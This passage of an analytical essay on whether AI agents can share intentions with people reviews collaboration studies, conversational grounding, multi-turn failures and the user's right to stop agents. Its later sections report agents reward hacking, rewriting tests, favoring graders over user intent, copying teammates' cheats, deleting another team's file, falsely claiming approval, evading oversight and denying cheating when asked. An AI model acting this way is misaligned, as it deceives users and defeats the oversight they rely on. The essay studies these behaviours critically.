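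In a second experiment, with 142 people, Jones and colleagues told GPT-5 to use short descriptions based on what a figure resembled. Its messages became as short as people's, and accuracy with human partners rose slightly but stayed well below that of human pairs, so wordiness alone did not explain the gap. Jones and colleagues suggest that people and the model see different things in the figures. They ran GPT-5 with little reasoning in both experiments, and stronger models have come out since, so a current model might do better.

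An AI partner can be more productive at work. In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) randomly assigned 2,234 people to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report with either another person or an AI agent. All participants knew which kind of partner they had. The agent could chat, write and edit text, and choose or generate images, but only the person could submit an ad.

People with an AI partner each produced 50% more ads than people with a human partner, so one person with an AI made about three quarters as many ads as a team of two people. The AI teams wrote better text, the human teams chose better images, and the AI teams' ads were more alike. When the ads ran on the social network X, where users saw them about 4.9 million times, those from the two kinds of team did about equally well overall.

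People with an AI partner also worked differently, sending 56% more messages but making 73% fewer direct edits to the text. They gave more instructions and suggestions, while people in human teams used more of their messages to build rapport and show concern for each other. Friendly conversation was associated with higher productivity in human teams and lower productivity in AI teams, but the researchers didn't assign people to a conversational style, so friendliness may not have caused the difference. People seem to have treated the AI more like an assistant than a colleague, so Bratman's account, which covers partners without a boss, may not apply to this kind of teamwork.

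### Changed plans, breakdowns and signals

In all of these trials, the person's goal stayed the same throughout a round, although the Minecraft assistant revised its idea of the house. *I've Changed My Mind* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot designed for cases where the goal does change. The robot helps a person cook one of 30 recipes without knowing which, and tracks which of the person's past steps could still belong to a single recipe. If no set of steps it is tracking fits any recipe, it concludes that the person has switched and looks for earlier steps that would still be useful for a new dish.

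In simulations covering all 870 possible switches between recipes, the robot's method settled on the new recipe sooner than three other methods did. In a demonstration, a researcher started a berry smoothie, then put yogurt in a glass instead of the blender. The robot inferred that the dish was now a fruit parfait and fetched oatmeal. This is a good example of adapting to a partner, but a single run with a researcher can't show how the robot would cope with people who don't know how it works.

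The robot also influences what the person does by taking on steps that many recipes share, such as fetching a bowl. This leaves the person with steps that reveal the dish. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026) used a similar strategy in cooking and in hide-and-seek, where the robot was the person's opponent.

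A language model can also infer a goal during a task. In a pilot for *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), an AI planner started with a 25% belief in each of four possible goals. Its average belief in the right goal rose as it watched the person and talked with them. The version that inferred goals needed the fewest steps, but people also finished the task with a version that didn't infer them.

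It is harder to judge from these results whether the AIs helped with their partners' roles. The advertising agent could do nearly everything its partner could, while the PARTNR robot couldn't wash dishes or turn on an appliance. But a count of the tasks an AI completes doesn't show whether it stepped in because its partner was struggling or was just working through its own list.

When something went wrong, people usually had to start the repair. They broke the misplaced blocks in Minecraft and made up for the robot's errors in PARTNR. In the first experiment with the abstract figures, GPT-5, when paired with a person, was no more likely to reuse its words from a description that had worked than from one that had failed. With the instructions to write more like a person, it favored descriptions that had worked.

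The agents in Overcooked and Minecraft could signal their intentions only by moving. Shaji and colleagues let language-model agents speak in a game where each partner held a tool the other needed to match colored boxes. People liked it when the agents said what they planned to do, though they wanted faster replies. *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (2025) goes further with a robot that can ask for help, propose how to divide the steps, explain that it can't do one of them, and accept or refuse a request. The robot can therefore negotiate a plan, which the carrying robots mostly couldn't do.

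### What a high score leaves open

*CollabBench* (2026) criticizes evaluations of language-model agents in games for often looking only at efficiency, such as the final score. A high team score may mostly reflect a capable human who works around the AI, as in PARTNR. Two AIs may score well together because of habits that no person shares. Even when the AI clearly contributes, as in Minecraft, the score doesn't show whether the person's participation matters to it.

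*Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) draws on Hanabi games in which 94 people each played with a person and two kinds of AI. It says that players implicitly agree to pursue a shared goal when they enter the game. That is reasonable for two people, who could have declined to play or walked out. An AI agent that someone loaded into the game had no such choice, so its presence is not evidence of the kind of agreement Gilbert has in mind.

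In *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) argue that fluent interaction doesn't establish shared understanding. They want evaluations to test whether an agent anticipates its partner, asks for clarification when it should and recovers from misunderstandings, over time and with different partners. Experimenters could add the kind of interruption that psychologists use with toddlers. In a kitchen task where either the person or the agent can make the soup alone, the person could stop halfway through, sometimes after agreeing to cook together and sometimes without any agreement. If the agent tried harder to bring back a person who had agreed, that would be much better evidence of a joint commitment than success at making soup, however often the pair succeeded.

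## Language-model agents in everyday use

Experimenters usually give both partners the goal at the start, or at least know it themselves. In everyday use, people explain what they want as they go, leave things out and may not check the result closely. Conversation logs and audits show how AI systems behave as partners under these conditions.

### Who does the work of understanding

If a friend asks you to book a table for Friday, you might ask, "Lunch or dinner?" This is an example of grounding, the process by which conversation partners establish that they understand each other.

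*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) analyzes three sets of conversation logs. In two, people chatted with OpenAI's models, and in the third, a person played the assistant. A language model labeled what each turn contributed to mutual understanding, and its labels agreed reasonably well with human annotators' labels on a sample.

| | Chats with a model | Chats with a human assistant |
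|---|---|---|
| Users' turns that clarify | 6% | 3% |
| Assistants' turns that clarify | 2% | 2% |
| User follow-ups for each assistant follow-up | 15.6 | 1.7 |
| Assistants' turns that give more than the user asked for | 45% | 5% |

The paper's abstract reports that models were three times less likely to clarify than humans, but the humans in that comparison were the models' users. The people who played the assistant clarified just as rarely as the models did, though their tasks may have been clearer. Shaikh and colleagues warn that differences between the datasets make them hard to compare directly.

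The figures on follow-ups and excessive answers are better evidence of a difference, because the human assistants behaved differently from the models on these measures. A model tends to guess what the user needs and add extra material in case the guess is wrong, leaving the user to sort it out. Corrections and rephrased requests together make up about 23% of users' turns with models, compared with 7% with human assistants.

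Models also acknowledged requests very often, for example by restating them. Levesque and colleagues thought that people say "OK" and "uh-huh" to keep track of what they both believe. A model's acknowledgments are of little use for this if it gives them whether or not it has understood the request.

In one set of logs, 12% of users' first turns showed that something had gone wrong. After such a turn, the next was also some kind of correction 30% of the time. Early misunderstandings may cause later ones, but the pattern may also arise because some requests are harder than others.

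Shaikh and colleagues also built a test from real requests, some of which seemed to need a clarifying question before an answer. Models from 2024 and early 2025 almost always answered directly when no question was needed, but responded as the test required in only 2% of the other cases. The test is somewhat harsh, since it expects a clarifying question in reply to "What causes tailbone pain?", when a list of common causes would be a reasonable answer. A small open model did much better when a second program predicted which requests would cause trouble and told it to ask, so the model could ask questions but was poor at deciding when to.

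### Instructions that arrive in pieces

Suppose a user asks how long Jay needs to prepare for a snowball fight, then adds that he makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60. An assistant that answers now will say three hours. If the user then mentions that two snowballs melt every 15 minutes, Jay gains only 12 an hour and needs five hours, so the assistant has to correct its first answer.

Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested 15 language models on tasks in which another model played the user and revealed at most one piece of the instructions per turn. Average performance fell from 90% with complete instructions to 65%. The paper also gives the average drop as 35% and as 39%, so its exact size is unclear. Every model did worse, even in conversations of only two turns.

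The models' best attempts were only slightly worse than before, but the gap between their best and worst attempts grew a lot. They often filled in missing details with assumptions, proposed a full solution too early, and kept relying on it after new information arrived. People also plan before they know everything, but partners whose plans must mesh, as Bratman requires, need to be ready to change the details when they learn more about what the other wants.

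Nobody told the models that more information was coming. The simulated user was also more orderly than many real users and always eventually supplied everything the model needed. Laban and Hayashi therefore expect real conversations to go worse. But a real user might point out the mistake, which could help.

Both studies used models that are now far behind the best ones, so these gaps may have narrowed. A later paper, *SeDT* (2026), proposes a way to make models more reliable over several turns, and notes that models tend to give too little attention to requirements mentioned in the middle of a conversation.

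Asking more questions doesn't always make an assistant a better partner, since one that asks about everything isn't much help. Mirsky and colleagues describe a personal assistant that organizes a busy week. Moving a routine appointment without asking may be fine, but canceling an important meeting may not be. Yao's agent clearly should have asked before buying a sponsorship in Davos.

### Passing the checks without doing the job

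An agent can also understand a request and pursue something else. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a bug so that the software passes its tests, and the agent rewrites the tests instead. The programmer cared about the tests only as a sign that the software worked. This is an example of reward hacking. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines reward hacking as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent.

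Ward and colleagues' test for intention can distinguish an agent that intends to produce working software from one that intends only to pass the software's tests. If those tests were certain to pass whatever the agent did, the first agent would still fix the bug, while the second would have no reason to. The second agent doesn't share the programmer's goal even in Butterfill's undemanding sense, because it and the programmer aren't working towards a single outcome.

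The AI safety company Gray Swan measures how often language-model agents cheat. In December 2026, its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* listed results for 20 models, averaged over 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a rate of 62.8% for another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash.

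In one of the runs Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. The agent may have been careless rather than deceptive, but it freed up the space in a way that almost nobody making the request would want. People leave conditions such as "don't delete files in use" unstated because they expect a partner to understand the point of the job.

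Language-model agents vary widely in how often they cheat, which suggests that frequent cheating is avoidable. Even models from one developer differ greatly, so training and design probably matter a lot. A general claim about whether "AI agents" share their users' goals is therefore not very informative, because an agent that cheats in most runs is a much worse candidate for a partner than one that cheats in fewer than one in a hundred.

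A low cheating rate still doesn't prove that a model cares about a task's purpose, since it may only have learned to avoid familiar kinds of cheating. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private so that developers can't train on them, which makes this explanation less likely. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) cites a finding that models that don't cheat on standard tasks may cheat on harder versions. Rogero also found that studies disagree about whether more capable models cheat more often.

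### Knowing what the user wants

Rogero reproduces results from a 2025 test by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, in which plain instructions made little difference to how often agents cheated. The cheating rate was 80% with the original prompt, 80% when METR added "Please do not cheat", and 95% when METR asked agents to use only methods the task's designer had probably intended. This suggests that the agents had not misunderstood the request, so better goal inference may not prevent such cheating.

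Rogero also describes an experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo Research trained a model, o3, on statements about what users and developers wanted and what the automatic grader would reward. When these conflicted, o3 strongly favored the grader, increasingly so as training progressed. This is a serious problem for the idea that inferring a partner's goal is enough for alignment. In an assistance game, the machine's objective is the person's success, and it only has to find out how to achieve it. These agents had the relevant information but often pursued the score anyway.

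Whether a model has permission to exploit its tests seems to affect what else it learns. Anthropic found that models which learned to cheat in training also became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage safety research. According to Rogero, telling the model during training that it was allowed to exploit the tests was a fairly successful remedy. Researchers don't fully understand why, but a model with permission may learn to take shortcuts without learning to act against what people have asked of it.

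Agents may also follow each other instead of the user. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with a total of 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat, and 94% cheated if the record showed that the teammate's work had been accepted. An agent that rarely cheats alone may therefore cheat more often in a team. An agent might reasonably take acceptance as evidence of what the user would tolerate, but most agents also copied a cheat labeled as rejected, which is hard to explain as an attempt to give the user what they wanted.

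### Cheating outside the laboratory

The research organization Transluce studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. *Measuring Coding Agent Misalignment in the Wild* reports that severe cases of misrepresenting success and of evading oversight each occurred in about 2% of sessions. Some agents added code to a project's main version without authorization, or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved it. A 2% rate may be tolerable for a hobby project, but someone who runs four sessions a day would meet such a case about every two weeks.

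METR's catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent went beyond what it was supposed to do and deceived someone about it. The catalogue does not measure how often such behavior occurs.

Users complain more about agents that do too much than about reward hacking. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of misbehavior. A language model sorted them into overlapping categories, labeling 43% as "overeagerness" and 6% as reward hacking. The reports are unverified, and people are more likely to notice an unwanted change than a cleverly faked result. Still, they resemble Shaikh and colleagues' finding that models in conversation often gave people more than they had asked for.

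How an agent responds when someone confronts it also matters. In Gilbert's example, Queenie at least said "Sorry!" to Rom. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five leading models the UK's AI Security Institute tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked. An agent that denies what it did leaves its partner no basis for repairing the collaboration, whether or not the agent can owe anyone an apology.

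### The right to stop

Because agents sometimes behave like this, developers want people to be able to stop an agent without its agreement. In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*. *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026) reports that the draft bars the company's models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) notes that the code is meant to guide development from 2027. It therefore doesn't show how current models behave. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models also prioritizes not undermining human oversight.

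Rules that let a user stop an agent without consulting it conflict with Gilbert's concurrence condition, under which one party can't end a shared intention alone. If a user stops an agent this way halfway through a task, then on Gilbert's view either the user has wronged the agent, the two had a special understanding that allowed it, or they never had a joint commitment. Few people would accept that the user has wronged the agent. Someone who also denies that there was a special understanding will conclude that oversight rules out full partnership.

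Bratman's account can more easily accommodate the user's ability to switch the agent off, because it allows either partner to end a shared intention by changing their mind. But it covers only groups in which nobody has authority over the others, and a user can normally tell an agent what to do and how to do it. If the user dictates every step, the two have little to bargain over and few separate plans to fit together.

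### Captain and crew

People seem to share intentions even under unequal authority. A ship's captain can order the crew to turn back without asking for their consent, but it would be odd to infer that the captain and crew weren't sailing to port together before the order. The navigator and the engineer still help each other, speak up when something is wrong, and make plans that have to fit with the captain's. Bratman's conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so his account doesn't rule out a shared intention in such a crew.

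Gilbert can also allow for the captain's power to end the voyage, because the crew members agreed to it in advance by signing on. This is the kind of special understanding she has in mind. One could object that an AI agent never signed on and is more like a sailor forced into the navy, since its developer trained it to accept being stopped.

However, this objection is hard to reconcile with Gilbert's view that the tennis player who agreed under threat is still committed. On that view, a lack of free choice doesn't by itself prevent a joint commitment. She requires that both parties openly express readiness. The terms could include a right to stop, which developers already publish. It remains unclear whether a language model that says "I'll take care of it" expresses readiness or only appears to, but the same doubt would apply to an agent with no off switch.

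A more important difference is that the crew have claims on the captain. They can demand wages and safe conditions, and complain if the captain abandons them on an island. By most accounts, a user who closes the window in the middle of a task owes the agent nothing. Anyone who thinks partners must be answerable to each other can therefore accept that captains and crews share intentions and still deny that users and agents do. They would deny it because the agent has no claims on the user, rather than because only one side can stop.

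Oversight leaves room for disagreement, because an agent can object to an order to stop and still obey it. If an agent has moved half the records in a customer database to a new system when the user tells it to stop, it should say so. On Roth's account, a partner can challenge a decision to leave, and an agent that obeys could still do this.

The captain's authority also resembles developers' rules more closely than the off-switch game does. A crew generally obeys because of the captain's position, without estimating how likely the captain is to be right. Developers likewise want their models to accept being stopped even when they are confident, because a model may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values without knowing it. In the off-switch game, a robot that was confident enough in its own judgment had reason to ignore a fallible person.

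A user's right to stop an agent doesn't seem to rule out a shared intention in Bratman's functional sense. Cheating is a bigger obstacle, because an agent that accepts every order to stop may still be working towards something other than what the user wants. Cheating also makes the right to stop less useful, because a user who is falsely told that all the tests have passed sees no reason to intervene.

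Even a well-timed stop can leave people with conflicting plans. If a user stops the assistant halfway through rescheduling the week's meetings, some colleagues may have new invitations while others still plan to come at the old time. Mirsky and colleagues propose that agent systems keep a record of who is responsible for what and which commitments are outstanding. An agent with such a record could stop at once and tell the user which colleagues still need to hear about the change.
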